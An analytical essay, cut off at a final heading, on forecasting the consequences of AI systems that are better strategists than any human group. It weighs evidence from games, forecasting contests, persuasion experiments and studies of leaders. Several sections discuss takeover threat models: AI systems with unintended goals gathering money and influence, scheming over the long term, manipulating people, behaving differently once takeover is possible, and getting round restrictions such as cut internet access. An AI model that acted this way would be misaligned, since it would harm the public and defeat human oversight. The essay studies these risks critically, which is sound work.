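# How to reason about the consequences of AI strategic abilities that no one has yet seen

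## What strategic ability is and what has to be predicted

Strategic ability is skill at getting results in the real world by predicting events, influencing people, gathering resources and adjusting long-term plans. People who run large companies, command armies or lead governments depend on it. AI systems already have parts of it, and researchers have begun to ask what would happen if an AI system had more of it than any group of people. Nobody has observed such a system, so anyone who wants to know its effects has to infer them from theory, history, games, forecasting contests, experiments on persuasion, written scenarios or expert opinion.

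Governments writing rules for AI agents, and companies deciding how much money and access to give them, need some view of what a better strategist could do before they have seen one. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in a guide on their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, warn policymakers against "the false comfort of prediction" and recommend resilience, meaning institutions that can absorb shocks nobody foresaw. That is sensible advice, but policymakers still have to decide how large a shock to prepare for, just as a town building a flood wall has to choose its height.

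### The parts of strategic ability

In February 2025 a member of LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI risk at length, proposed a new milestone for AI progress. Writing under a user name, benwr (2025), in *Not all capabilities will be created equal*, suggested watching for "strategically superhuman" agents, meaning AI systems whose skill at acting strategically in the real world exceeds that of even the most capable human groups. The post breaks the skill down into at least these parts:

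- modelling and predicting the world in some broad domain, above all individual people and groups of people;
- social skill, which includes persuasion, manipulation, delegation and coalition building;
- planning and acquiring resources over years, and changing the plan as the situation changes.

A corporate takeover uses all of these abilities. The buyer has to guess how regulators and the target's shareholders will react, win enough of them over, and keep the financing together for a year or two while interest rates move and rivals make their own offers. The buyer will not complete the purchase if they forecast well but cannot persuade anyone, or if they are persuasive but misjudge the regulator.

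The reason to use this milestone instead of "artificial general intelligence" or "superintelligence" is that those terms leave open which abilities matter. A system that beats people at everything is by definition a better strategist, but it also has many abilities that don't affect the balance of power, and some of those may be harder to build. An agent that is bad at solving Rubik's cubes, for example, can pay someone to solve them. AI systems might also improve one another very fast at research but remain weak strategists, because they would have few chances to deal with people during training and so would learn little about them. benwr mentions this possibility but does not find it plausible.

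The post predicts that existential risk from AI will arrive no sooner than agents with human-level strategic ability, and probably soon after them. This is a strong claim about consequences, and a reader can accept the post's definition of the milestone without accepting the claim. benwr concedes that the definition is about as vague as the terms it would replace.

Calling a system a "superhuman" strategist is vague without a task, a setting and a human group to compare it with. Ability at persuasion, for example, depends on what the persuader is asking for. The forum post *Superhuman isn't well specified* describes a hypothetical system that is superhuman at getting people to donate $5 but worse than a human at getting them to join a monastery. The same problem applies to planning and coalition building, so there is no single scale on which a system passes "the best humans" on a particular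 day.

A reader of benwr's post objected that humanity has surely not lost control of anything if someone runs a small agent on a laptop, with no safeguards and little money, and it achieves little. benwr replied that the definition concerns situated action, meaning what an agent can get done in its actual circumstances, and that better strategic reasoning is not enough to meet it. An agent sealed inside a perfect simulation has no strategic power, however well it plans. The agent on the laptop would qualify only if it had the resources to act as effectively as the most capable human groups.

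This reply keeps attention on agents that could matter. But if an agent counts as strategically superhuman only once it has resources to rival the strongest organisations, then "a strategically superhuman agent would have large effects" is nearly true by definition. The informative questions are how far skill makes up for a lack of resources, and how quickly a skilled agent can turn few resources into many. We can ask them only if we count skill and resources separately.

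### Capability and consequence

A capability is something a system can do, and its consequences are what changes in the world as a result. Radiology shows that a capability may not have the consequences people expect. Radiologists' employment and wages are still rising, as the journalist Derek Thompson points out, even though software that reads medical images seemed likely to put them out of work. Reading the scan is one step in a hospital's work. Somebody also has to buy the software, check its output, talk to the patient and answer for mistakes.

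*AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Narayanan and Kapoor that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in 2025, distinguishes capability from power, which it defines as "the ability to modify one's environment". Narayanan and Kapoor describe the worry about advanced AI in two steps: rising capability gives AI systems more power, and more power leads to a loss of human control. People can intervene at either step. Much AI safety research focuses on the second and tries to make powerful systems behave well. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather keep capable systems from becoming powerful, through monitoring, limits on access and the ordinary slowness with which organisations change.

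The consequences of AI strategic ability depend partly on how much autonomy organisations hand over, so they can arrive before or after the ability itself. *Can AI Do Strategy?* (2026), the introductory essay to a special issue of the journal *Strategy Science*, predicts that AI will enter strategic work where its performance is easiest to measure, even if the deepest reasoning happens elsewhere. Good strategy is hard to measure, so this would delay the consequences of real strategic ability. But *AI as Strategist*, a chapter by RAND, cites evidence of "cognitive surrender", in which people faced with tiring and uncertain problems hand their judgment to a model. If leaders behave that way, an AI system could shape large decisions before anyone has shown that it makes them well.

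Consequences are also harder to forecast than capabilities, because the forecaster has to get the capability right and then everything people do in response. In 2021 the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo wrote an essay on what the world would look like in 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor, in their AI as Normal Technology guide, call its predictions about the technology "eerily accurate" but judge that its predictions about society mostly got the direction of change wrong, which Kokotajlo has conceded. One essay proves little, but this one fits the expected pattern.

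### Four questions about a better strategist

Disagreements about superhuman strategists tend to mix up four questions that are better asked separately: how much better than the best humans a strategist can be, how much each gain in skill changes outcomes, what resources each side starts with, and how everyone else responds. Katja Grace's essay for the research group AI Impacts, *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), touches on all four.

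Headroom is the distance between the best human performance and the best possible performance. Tic-tac-toe has none, because a careful child already plays perfectly. Some everyday objects have little, and Grace guesses that forks are already 95% as good as forks can be. Complexity can also remove headroom. Weather is chaotic, so small measurement errors grow until they make the forecast useless, and a far more intelligent forecaster could probably not predict much further ahead than people do now. If politics resembles the weather, a superhuman strategist will be surprised about as often as a good human one. Headroom is more likely where speed of thought limits performance, or where people rely on clumsy mental methods, as they did in arithmetic before calculators. Nobody knows how much headroom there is in the abilities that make up strategy. Grace guesses that there is a lot, but adds that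 this is not obvious.

Returns to skill are a separate question from performance, because a large gain in performance can change an outcome greatly or hardly at all. If two firms bid for one contract, a slightly better bid wins all of it, and a much better bid wins nothing more. A baker whose bread improves by a tenth may gain a few customers. Returns can also be low because the work needs many people. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took about a hundred thousand people several years, and Grace notes that it still took years with the mathematician John von Neumann working on it. Strategy includes tasks of each kind. Winning a close election seems similar to winning the contract, while running a ministry well is perhaps more like improving the bread.

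Starting resources include money, computing power, legal rights, allies, reputation and other parties' willingness to sign agreements. An AI system may have very few of these. It may have no property, vote or wages, and people may distrust it on principle. But it may also start with a lot, if a company or a government puts it in charge of a budget. One participant in the discussion under benwr's post doubted that better strategy alone would achieve much, but agreed that a system with superior strategy and $10 billion "could do a fair bit of damage". Nearly all of the difference in expected harm between a system with a laptop and one with $10 billion comes from the money, since the assumed skill is almost the same.

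The results of a strategy also depend on how other players respond. Rivals copy a successful method, audiences grow wary of it and legislators ban it. Grace imagines excellent AI prosecutors facing excellent AI defence lawyers, with verdicts much the same as before. People who use AI tools may also keep pace with AI agents for some time. But a strategist with something to offer will also find partners, and building a coalition partly means choosing whom to approach.

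Two people may agree that an AI system could become far more persuasive than any human and still expect very different consequences, because one thinks mainly of the millions of people it could talk to at once and the other of how quickly the public learned to ignore junk mail. More evidence about persuasive skill will not settle their disagreement. Chess results are also evidence only about skill. An ordinary game gives both sides equal material and lets no outsider interfere, so a machine's victory shows that it is possible to play better than humans, but not what resources an AI system would have outside the game or how people would respond to it.

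### Where AI stands in December 2026

Progress is fastest on long tasks with a checkable result. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, rates tasks by how long people need to finish them and looks for the longest ones a model can complete. It updated this measure in November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), a news report that draws on The Information, recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. AI systems also now solve important open problems in mathematics. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, the forecaster Robert de Neufville (2026) gives this as one reason he no longer thinks language models are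 ill suited to forecasting.

AI systems have matched or surpassed strong human performers on two components of strategic ability, forecasting and persuasion. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that teams of the best forecasting bots and of professional forecasters finished the summer of 2026 in a statistical tie. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI systems changed people's views more than champion debaters and professional canvassers did in text conversations.

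Models' judgment lags behind their coding ability. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful; the models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Both tasks are closer to strategy than coding is, because no automatic check can show whether the model has done well.

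No one has demonstrated a superhuman strategist in the full sense. Contestants in a forecasting contest are given their questions, and the persuasion experiments measured single conversations. A strategist also has to work out which questions matter, hold allies together for years and compete for money. RAND's chapter on AI strategists presents nations guided mainly by AI models as "a radical future". The lack of a demonstration is only weak evidence that the ability is far away, because nobody has run a fair test against the best human groups, which would take years and put real resources at stake.

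### Terms used in forecasting the unobserved

A reference class is a set of past cases similar enough to a new one to give a starting estimate. For example, the share of past restaurants that survived five years is a starting estimate of whether a new one will. For a superhuman strategist, the estimate depends mostly on which class is chosen. Large corporations can already do things far beyond any individual, and states mostly keep them in check. The rise of humans over the other apes gives a much more alarming estimate, and neither comparison is obviously the right one.

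A lower bound is an estimate of what an able agent could achieve using only methods already understood, such as hiring people, lobbying or fraud. If those methods would be enough for some result, the estimate does not depend on inventions that nobody can describe. It still depends on whether the agent has access to the methods and on how opponents who also know them would respond.

A conditional forecast gives the probability of one thing if another happens. In Epoch AI's *Disagreements on AGI timelines*, a discussion among researchers who study AI trends, one speaker is only 70 to 80% sure that economic growth would exceed 30% a year even if AI systems became as good as humans at everything, at a modest computing cost. Suppose someone with this view thinks there is a 60% chance that such systems will exist by 2040. If we use 75% for the conditional forecast, the chance that they will exist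 by then and be of the kind that brings such growth is 0.60 × 0.75, or 45%. The capability therefore reaches even odds before 2040. If the growth can come only through such systems, it reaches even odds after 2040, even with no delay between the two.

The condition in a conditional forecast about strategy needs the same care. "If an AI system becomes a better strategist than any government" doesn't specify how much money the system controls, whom it can talk to, or whether its rivals have similar systems. Two forecasters who make different assumptions about these details are answering different questions.

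## Why people may underestimate a better strategist

Forecasters can agree on every detail of a condition and still misjudge its consequences. Some writers on AI risk argue that people usually underestimate a strategist better than any human. They offer three main explanations: people assume that the most skilled humans are close to the best possible, they do not believe such a strategist could win until someone names the winning plan, and they judge new things by what they have seen before.

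### Whether the best humans are near the top

In 2025 Rob Bensinger and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt work on superintelligent AI, published *The Problem*, an essay on why they expect such AI to be fatal. It lists four errors that lead analysts to underestimate the danger, including overrating human ability relative to what is possible. Part of the argument is about hardware. Transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons can fire, computers can hold far more in working memory than people can, and engineers can sometimes give an AI system ten times the computing power with ten times as many chips.

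Chess is a clear case of people overrating themselves. A world champion's play in 1950 had much room for improvement, but people had studied the game for centuries and could easily have believed it was nearly perfect. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) puts a modern program's expected win rate against the strongest human player of all time at 98.8%.

In draughts, by contrast, the best human players seem to have been fairly close to perfect play. In 1994 the program Chinook took the world title from Marion Tinsley after six draws, when Tinsley withdrew with cancer. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* recounts that a Canadian team worked out perfect play from the opening position in 2007 and that it leads to a draw, so a person who makes no serious mistake can hold even a perfect machine to a draw. Nobody could have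 learned how close the best players were to perfect play just by watching them beat other people. Similarly, the fact that some generals or campaign managers outclass their rivals does not show how much better a strategist could be.

MIRI's essay also claims that as soon as AI can do something at all, or very soon afterwards, it "vastly outstrips any human's ability" to do it. When the essay appeared on LessWrong, a commenter asked for a citation and said the claim was so far false for Go, chess, mathematics, essay writing, coding, recognising dogs in pictures and shopping online. A defender conceded that the passage was "decidedly hyperbolic" and noted that chess programs comparable to human players existed by the mid-1960s but took about 40 years to become far better than anyone. The defender suggested a milder claim, that once AI rivals professionals at a task, people usually cannot compete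 for more than a handful of years. The critic accepted the essay's point about headroom and objected only to its claim about speed.

AI Impacts has estimated how long AI took to pass through the range of human performance in several tasks. The figures below come from its *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) and its pages on draughts, Go, the video game StarCraft and ImageNet, a test in which programs sort photographs into categories.

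| Task | Start and end of the passage | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner (1957) to above the best human rating (2006) | About 49 |
| English draughts | Beginner (about 1956) to roughly level with the best player (1994) | About 38 |
| Go | Beginner (before 1987) to best in the world (2017) | More than 30 |
| StarCraft | Beginner to high professional level | About 21 |
| ImageNet | Untrained person (2012) to trained person (2015) | 3 |

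The early dates are rough, because few people rated weak programs carefully. The ImageNet standard for a trained person also rests on little data, since it is the score of the better of two people who practised the task. The time measured also depends heavily on the starting level. *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017), a post on the blog Slate Star Codex, points out that Go programs went from never having won a professional game to overwhelming world champion in six months. Measured from beginner level, the climb took more than thirty years. MIRI's milder claim starts at professional level, and the Go result fits that claim well.

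General-purpose models have crossed the human range on written tests much faster than game programs did in games. General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* places groups of people on the same scale as AI models by treating each group as a test-taker. On technical and scientific questions, the best models passed average people in December 2022, skilled non-specialists in February 2024 and experts in the subject in May 2025, a span of 29 months. *What AI scores (while we can still keep score)* reports that in competition mathematics, AI first matched a student who qualifies for the AIME, a selective American exam, in 2024, and that AI systems got perfect scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2026.

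These newer results favour MIRI's milder claim over the record from board games. But they come from questions with known answers, and the Policy Lab had only two to four scores for most of its human groups. It also left out eight tests that people find easy and AI models find hard. With those tests included, average people scored higher than the experts, an absurd result which suggests that people and AI models do not fit on a single scale. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026), a philosophy paper, argues that we should expect this because AI systems combine superhuman abilities with errors that few humans would make. A strategist needs several abilities at once. An AI system might pass the best human forecasters years before it can hold a coalition together, and the ability that developed most slowly would then determine how long the system took to pass through the human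 range in strategy.

AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* concludes that differences between people provide little evidence about how fast AI will improve. Some people expect AI to cross the human range "in a blink" because the slowest and cleverest people have almost identical brains, which they take to mean that the range is narrow. AI Impacts' *Making or breaking a thinking machine* rejects this argument. Breaking one random part of a machine can make it much worse, but that doesn't mean the machine was easy to design or that adding a random part would improve it. Much of the variation among people may come from harmful mutations, which are breakages of this kind.

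A slow passage from human-level to superhuman strategy would change the forecast because people would be better prepared for the first superhuman strategist. Suppose AI systems about as good as human strategists exist for three years before much better ones do. Governments and companies would see what such systems can do and find the danger harder to dismiss. Researchers could study them for signs of bad behaviour and use them to help control stronger systems. A government facing the first superhuman strategist would also have AI advisers that were nearly as good. One participant in the LessWrong discussion guessed that a three-year window would make an AI takeover about three times less likely.

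Another participant denied that gradual progress removes the central problem. If a city raises a dragon, what it learns from the baby has to carry over to an adult strong enough to burn the city, whether the dragon grows up in a day or a decade. This is a serious argument about whether developers can trust a system once it is powerful. It has less force against the point about advisers, because a city with a hundred well-trained adolescent dragons is better defended than a city with none, provided the dragons stay on the city's side.

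### The demand for a named plan

People who hear that a superhuman strategist could defeat a government usually ask how, and if nobody can describe the plan, it is natural to conclude that there isn't one. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, and Nate Soares, its president, reply to a version of this in *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They write that they could not predict the moves the chess program Stockfish 17 would make against them, since they would have to play as well as it does, but they could easily predict that it would win.

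Yudkowsky had used a more everyday example years before, in *Belief in Intelligence*. A friend drives him to the airport through an unfamiliar city, and he cannot guess the next turn but is confident they will arrive. *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in the online AI reference work Arbital, names this state of mind after the science-fiction author Vernor Vinge. Vinge once tried to write a story about a person with amplified intelligence, and the editor John Campbell returned it, explaining that neither Vinge nor anyone else could write it.

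We can be sure of a result even when we are unsure of every step towards it. Suppose, for example, that a game lasts ten turns and a player has three plausible moves on each turn. One move keeps the game winnable and the other two lose, but you cannot tell which is which, so the best you can do is give each move a probability of one third.

Suppose an expert always finds the right move, while a random player picks each of the three moves a third of the time. Your forecast of the next move is the same for both players, and your chance of naming the expert's full sequence of ten moves is (1/3)¹⁰, or 1 in 59,049. Yet you can be certain that the expert will win, while the random player has only a 1 in 59,049 chance. You can't work out the result from your probabilities for the moves alone, because they leave out the fact that the expert's choices depend on which moves are good, which you don't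 know.

Arbital makes the same comparison between Deep Blue, the program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and an imaginary "RandomBlue" that picks its moves at random from your own guesses about what Deep Blue will play. If Deep Blue makes a move you thought unlikely, you should think your position is worse than you had believed, because it has probably found something you missed. If RandomBlue makes such a move, you should expect to win sooner.

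The example also shows how fragile the inference can be. If the expert finds the right move 99% of the time instead of always, the chance of winning falls to 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. Over a hundred turns, it falls to about 37%. A strategist needs extraordinary reliability to get a long series of steps right, but much less if they can recover from mistakes, as a driver can after a wrong turn.

We can be confident that Stockfish will beat us because we know its goal, it plays far better than we do, it starts from a position it can win, and it has beaten people many times before. Real-world strategy only partly meets these conditions.

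If a company directs an AI system to win a contract, everyone knows what success would look like. But if training has given the system a goal that nobody intended, outsiders cannot say what outcome it is working towards. They may still be able to predict some of its behaviour. In Arbital's example, people who found an alien machine could recognise cables that carry power efficiently without knowing what the power was for. MIRI argues similarly that money and influence help with almost any goal, so a capable system would probably gather them. That forecast is far vaguer than a forecast of checkmate, and a system with a modest or short-term goal might not gather resources.

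The size of the skill gap is unknown. In chess, Elo ratings measure playing strength, and the difference between two players' ratings gives their expected scores. A player rated 100 points above an opponent has an expected score of 64%, so predicting the winner is only modestly reliable. At a gap of about 770 points, the expected score is 98.8%. Strategy has no such ratings. Forecasting is one component of strategy, and the near tie between forecasting bots and professional forecasters in 2026 suggests that the gap there was still small. It may grow, but people disagree about how large it will become, so an argument that assumes a large gap will not persuade anyone who doubts it.

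The position may also be unwinnable. An excellent lawyer can have a hopeless case, and no betting system makes a long-run profit at a fair roulette wheel. Handicap chess is a better test than ordinary chess of how large a disadvantage skill can overcome. Asking for a plan is useful because one workable plan shows that the position is winnable and sets a lower bound on what a better strategist could do. If many able people search hard for a plan and fail, that is some evidence that the position is difficult, although a better strategist might still find one they missed.

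A superhuman strategist has no track record. We trust Stockfish because it has won so many games, and Yudkowsky expects a friend driving to the airport to arrive because people who make that trip nearly always do. The nearest substitutes are records in narrower tasks and the records of weaker AI systems. If AI passes slowly through the range of human strategic ability, people will see how often middling AI strategists win and whether they win more as they improve. If it passes through quickly, people will have little evidence of this kind.

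The Stockfish argument therefore shows that a plan can exist even when nobody can name it, but not that a superhuman strategist would win. To show that, we would need evidence about each side's position and the size of the gap in skill, and we can't get either from the fact that the moves are unpredictable.

### Judging from past experience

MIRI's list of errors also includes underestimating exponential growth, and psychologists have good evidence that people do this. In *Misperception of Exponential Growth* (1975), William Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people exponentially growing series, as numbers or as graphs, and asked them to extend the series by intuition. It was not unusual for two-thirds of the participants to give answers below a tenth of the correct value. Neither an explanation of exponential growth nor everyday experience with growing quantities improved their answers.

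The economists Victor Stango and Jonathan Zinman found the same tendency outside the laboratory. Their *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance* (2009) used surveys of American households, in which people tended to underestimate the interest rate implied by a loan's repayments. Households with a stronger bias borrowed more and saved less, even after Stango and Zinman allowed for many other differences between households.

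This bias can cause large errors in forecasts of AI progress. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) gave early figures for METR's measure of task length. OpenAI's o3 model succeeded half the time on tasks that take a person about 110 minutes, and that length had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. Someone who extrapolated linearly from the 55 minutes added in the last seven months would predict tasks of about ten hours after five more years. Continued doubling would give about 700 hours, or four months of full-time work. For November 2026, nineteen months after o3's release, the linear forecast was about four hours and the exponential forecast about twelve. Models were by then reportedly finishing tasks that take a person about a working week, so even the exponential forecast was too low.

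Wagenaar and Sagaria's experiments used series that really were exponential, so participants only had to extend them. Someone forecasting AI also has to judge whether the growth will continue, and a person who extended every past boom without limit would greatly overestimate growth. Scored forecasts of AI progress test more directly whether people underestimate or overestimate it.

More importantly, the experiments do not show that people underestimate the effects of a growing ability. Whether an ability grows exponentially can depend on the unit used to measure it. AI Impacts' overview of human intelligence shows chess programs climbing from a rating of about 1300 to about 2800 over roughly forty years, which is close to a straight line in Elo points. But every 400 Elo points multiplies the ratio of expected game points won to game points lost by ten, so the climb multiplied that ratio by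 more than 5,000. Neither number measures what the extra strength is worth. A program already expected to score 98.8% against the best human could double its rating lead and gain only about one more game point in every hundred games.

Scores on work tasks can also be a poor guide to real-world effects. OpenAI built GDPval, a benchmark of realistic tasks from many occupations, with the help of hundreds of experts. Epoch AI reports that GPT-5.2 matched industry experts on it soon after the benchmark's release, while the economic effects of AI remained muted. Anyone who had used the rising scores to forecast the economy would have expected too much, at least for that period.

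Effects grow exponentially when each success supplies the means for the next. An agent that starts with $10,000, earns 20% a month and reinvests all of it would have about $800,000 after two years and over $500 million after five. Most people would guess far less than the second figure, and this is where the bias matters most for judging a strategist that starts with little. But hardly any investment keeps paying 20% a month as the sum grows, because good opportunities run out, rivals copy the method, and banks or regulators start to investigate. Such a forecast depends on how long the high return lasts, which the experiments on exponential growth don't help to estimate.

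### Whether anyone could refute the argument

A critic may object that someone could use an argument from unimaginable moves to dismiss any defence. If someone proposes cutting off the AI system's internet access or limiting its budget, for example, others can reply that a smarter agent would find a way round the restriction that no human can foresee. Because this reply applies equally to strong and weak defences, it does not help us decide which to build.

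The argument can still be tested, because it makes predictions that results can contradict. A prediction that Stockfish would beat the world champion would have been wrong if Stockfish had lost. Arbital explicitly rejects the idea that we can know nothing about minds better than our own. We also know some limits that hold for any player. Under the rules of chess, a side with only its king left cannot checkmate, however well it plays. Physical laws and a locked safe can limit a strategist in the same way, although people often misjudge how secure the safe is.

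I think this reply works only for forecasts that specify enough to fail.

The critic is right that the claim that an AI system "would win somehow" is hard to refute, but a trial could settle a more specific claim, such as that a certain system, with a budget of $1 million and a year to work, would win more market share than the best human team. Developers could run such trials with weaker systems long before a superhuman one exists. The argument would be weaker if more skilled systems did no better than less skilled ones across many trials, and stronger if their lead kept growing. MIRI would answer that nobody can rehearse the most dangerous case, because a system strong enough to take over might behave differently once it had the chance. That is a reason to interpret the trials cautiously, but they would still measure how much skill helps when resources are fixed.

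## How far strategic skill can change outcomes

Until someone runs such trials, the evidence on how much skill changes outcomes comes from theory about what any planner could predict and from the records of people who differed in skill.

### Pinball and the limits of prediction

Plans depend on predictions, and nobody can predict chaotic systems such as the weather far ahead. AI Impacts calculated how fast small errors grow in another chaotic system, a simplified game of pinball. Three disks, each 2 cm in radius, form a triangle with 5 cm gaps between them. A ball bounces between the disks without friction, and the player tries to launch it so that it stays among them as long as possible.

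Suppose two balls approach a disk on parallel paths a tiny distance d apart. Because the disk is curved, they strike it at slightly different angles. If its radius is R, the angles differ by at least d/R, and the reflection doubles the difference to 2d/R. When the balls reach the next disk, a distance L away, they are at least 2Ld/R apart. With R = 2 cm and L = 5 cm, this is 5d, so each bounce multiplies the error by at least five.

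Twelve bounces multiply an error in the ball's position by 5¹², or about 244 million. An error the width of an atom, 10⁻¹⁰ metres, becomes 2.4 cm. That is more than the radius of a disk, so if two balls started an atom's width apart, one could hit the centre of a disk while the other missed it. Quantum mechanics rules out a much smaller error, because fixing the ball's position more precisely makes its speed less certain. No player, however intelligent, can plan the ball's path for 12 bounces.

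Better equipment helps little. A player who can place the ball to within a tenth of a millimetre can plan about three bounces, and making the placement a million times more precise adds fewer than nine more bounces. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, conclude that intelligence has diminishing returns in any chaotic system. For example, beyond about ten days, a place's past climate is a better guide to its weather than a simulation. They also think chaos in the brain probably makes some important human behaviour unpredictable, which would make it harder for a superintelligent system to control a person precisely for long. Single neurons can behave chaotically, but nobody knows how much this affects what people do.

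Some people are still much better at pinball than others. Professionals catch the ball on a flipper, aim it at a ramp that scores points and returns it to them, and keep it away from the parts of the table where its path is chaotic. A company that cannot predict the economy five years ahead can do something similar by holding cash and signing long contracts. Patterns may also be predictable when single events are not, which is how insurers make money even though they cannot foresee individual accidents.

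The 12-bounce limit also assumes that the player launches the ball and never touches it again. A player who could nudge the ball after every bounce would only have to predict one bounce at a time. Most real strategists can adjust as they go, so chaos mainly rules out plans that fix a long series of precise steps in advance. An agent that reacts quickly and chooses predictable situations could still do very well, provided it has regular chances to act and its rivals don't counteract its adjustments.

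### Whether AI could win by long-range scheming

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, the computer scientists Barak and Edelman build a larger argument on this kind of unpredictability. They accept that AI systems will surpass people in many fields, but expect the gains to come mostly from work with short-term goals, meaning work that others can judge on its own merits, such as a bridge design or a piece of software. Raising a company's value over a decade is a long-term goal. It involves many people, and nobody can judge the strategy with confidence until the company has followed it.

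Barak and Edelman point out that an AI system trying to take control would have to beat people who have powerful AI tools of their own, not just humanity as it is today. They imagine two competing firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, the other run entirely by AI. They doubt that the all-AI firm would have much of an advantage.

Barak and Edelman's main reason is that elaborate forecasting models beat simple ones at short range but lose their lead as the horizon lengthens, until none does better than a rule of thumb. This is true of forecasts, and forecasting contests measure how soon it happens. But a strategist does not need to forecast the world ten years ahead to be powerful in ten years. An investor who does slightly better than the market every month can become rich without predicting anything beyond the next month. An AI system could likewise pursue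 a long-term goal through short-term successes, in the very fields where Barak and Edelman expect AI to excel. They could answer that people would have equally good short-term tools, but their case would then depend on who has the tools, and much less on how chaotic the world is.

Their evidence from human leaders is Swedish army entrance test scores for men in several occupations. The scores below are in standard deviations, a measure of spread. Someone one standard deviation above average outscores about 84% of people.

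| Occupation | Average score above the general average |
|---|---|
| Doctors | 1.2 |
| Economists | 1.0 |
| Lawyers and judges | 0.9 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 0.85 |
| Members of parliament | 0.7 |
| Mayors | 0.6 |
| Chief executives, 10 to 24 employees | 0.4 |

Barak and Edelman argue that if fast and accurate thinking were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of scorers on cognitive tests, about three standard deviations above average. In fact, the heads of large firms score lower than doctors. These averages, however, partly reflect how each occupation selects its members. Medical schools select on exam results and voters do not, so doctors could outscore mayors even if a high score helped mayors more. Among chief executives, scores also rise with the size of the firm, as we would expect if the ability were useful. The tests leave out most of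 what makes someone persuasive or good at holding a coalition together, and an AI system may have those abilities too. Barak and Edelman doubt this, remarking that superior intelligence is little help in getting a bone away from a dog. But AI systems have out-persuaded champion debaters in text conversations, which is evidence against their view, at least where the other party is an adult human.

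One reader of the essay, defending long-term thinking in science, rejected its division of occupations into short-term and long-term work. The mathematician Richard Hamilton set out a programme for proving the Poincaré conjecture long before anyone knew whether it would work, and Grigori Perelman later turned it into a proof. Many executives, by contrast, think about the next quarter, and many politicians think about the next election. If the reader is right, the Swedish scores do not compare short-term with long-term work.

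Barak and Edelman also doubt that training will produce long-term schemers. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for the results of its actions, works badly when the reward comes late. If each action has a 10% chance of leading to a dead end, only about one attempt in 200 gets through 50 actions, so the system seldom receives a reward to learn from. Chess programs can replay a game from an earlier position many times, but nobody can do that with a company. They argue that developers will therefore train powerful systems on short tasks, and that such systems will have no reason to sacrifice the present task for a distant goal. Their example is GPT-3, an early language model, which could have raised its total score by writing "blah" about ten times to make all its later words easy to predict. It didn't, because its training scored each word separately and used text that people had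 written.

This part of the essay is out of date because it describes reinforcement learning as having had very limited success outside games and other simple settings. Developers now use it to train general-purpose models, and the best models finish tasks that take a person about a week. A system trained on whole projects can learn to accept a loss early in the week for a gain later in it. Nobody can train a system directly on thousands of ten-year strategies, so the obstacle remains for the longest plans. We don't know how well habits learned over a week carry over to a decade.

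An AI system that cannot tell its one good long-range scheme from a hundred bad ones will probably try a bad one first, and people may catch it. Barak and Edelman therefore don't have to show that every such scheme fails, although another reader objected that they do because a system needs to find only one that works.

### Leaders who died in office

The Swedish scores describe who becomes a leader. Measuring how much difference a leader makes is harder, because voters and generals tend to remove leaders when things are already going badly. In *Do Leaders Matter?*, Jones and Olken (2005) avoided this problem by studying 57 national leaders who died in office of natural causes or in accidents between 1945 and 2000, since the timing of these deaths was unrelated to the economy. For each country, they compared average growth over the five years before the death with growth over the five years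 after, and asked whether the change was larger than usual.

Annual growth in these countries had a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points. If leaders made no difference, the change from one five-year average to the next would have a variance (the standard deviation squared) of 2 × 6²/5, or 14.4. Jones and Olken found a variance 31% higher, an excess of about 4.5. Each change involves two leaders, the one who died and the successor, so if their quality is unrelated, each accounts for about 2.25 of the excess. The square root of 2.25 is 1.5, so a leader one standard deviation better than average adds about 1.5 percentage points to annual growth, enough to make incomes 16% higher after a decade.

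The figure was 2.1 points for autocrats, and the effect was strongest where no political parties or legislature constrained the ruler. Jones and Olken could detect no effect on growth in democracies. The same pattern holds for monarchs. European dynasties chose rulers by birth, and centuries of marriage between relatives made some rulers less able, more or less at random. Ottinger and Voigtländer (2025) used this variation in *History's Masters* to study how rulers' ability affected their states. According to *Do Leaders Matter?*, NBER's summary of their research, they studied 331 monarchs in 13 states between 990 and 1800. An increase of one standard deviation in a ruler's ability raised the state's performance by 0.7 standard deviations. They found that the ruler's ability no longer mattered where parliaments checked the monarch.

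These effects are large, and institutions can evidently reduce them. But "leader quality" in the study of leaders' deaths means anything about a leader that affects growth, including what the leader wants. China grew by 1.7% a year under Mao Zedong and 5.9% a year afterwards, and much of the difference probably came from abandoning collective farms and the Cultural Revolution. Mao was a formidable strategist in the struggle for power, so the low growth under him reflects his aims and beliefs as well as his skill. The research on monarchs comes closer to measuring ability, though its measure of state performance is subjective.

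It is also hard to tell which leaders made a difference. *Leader Value Added* (Easterly and Pennings, 2020) estimated individual leaders' contributions to economic growth and found that few were statistically significant. Growth varies so much for other reasons that a lucky leader can look like a gifted one. People would have the same trouble judging an AI strategist unless they could see it work many times.

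### Chief executives and luck

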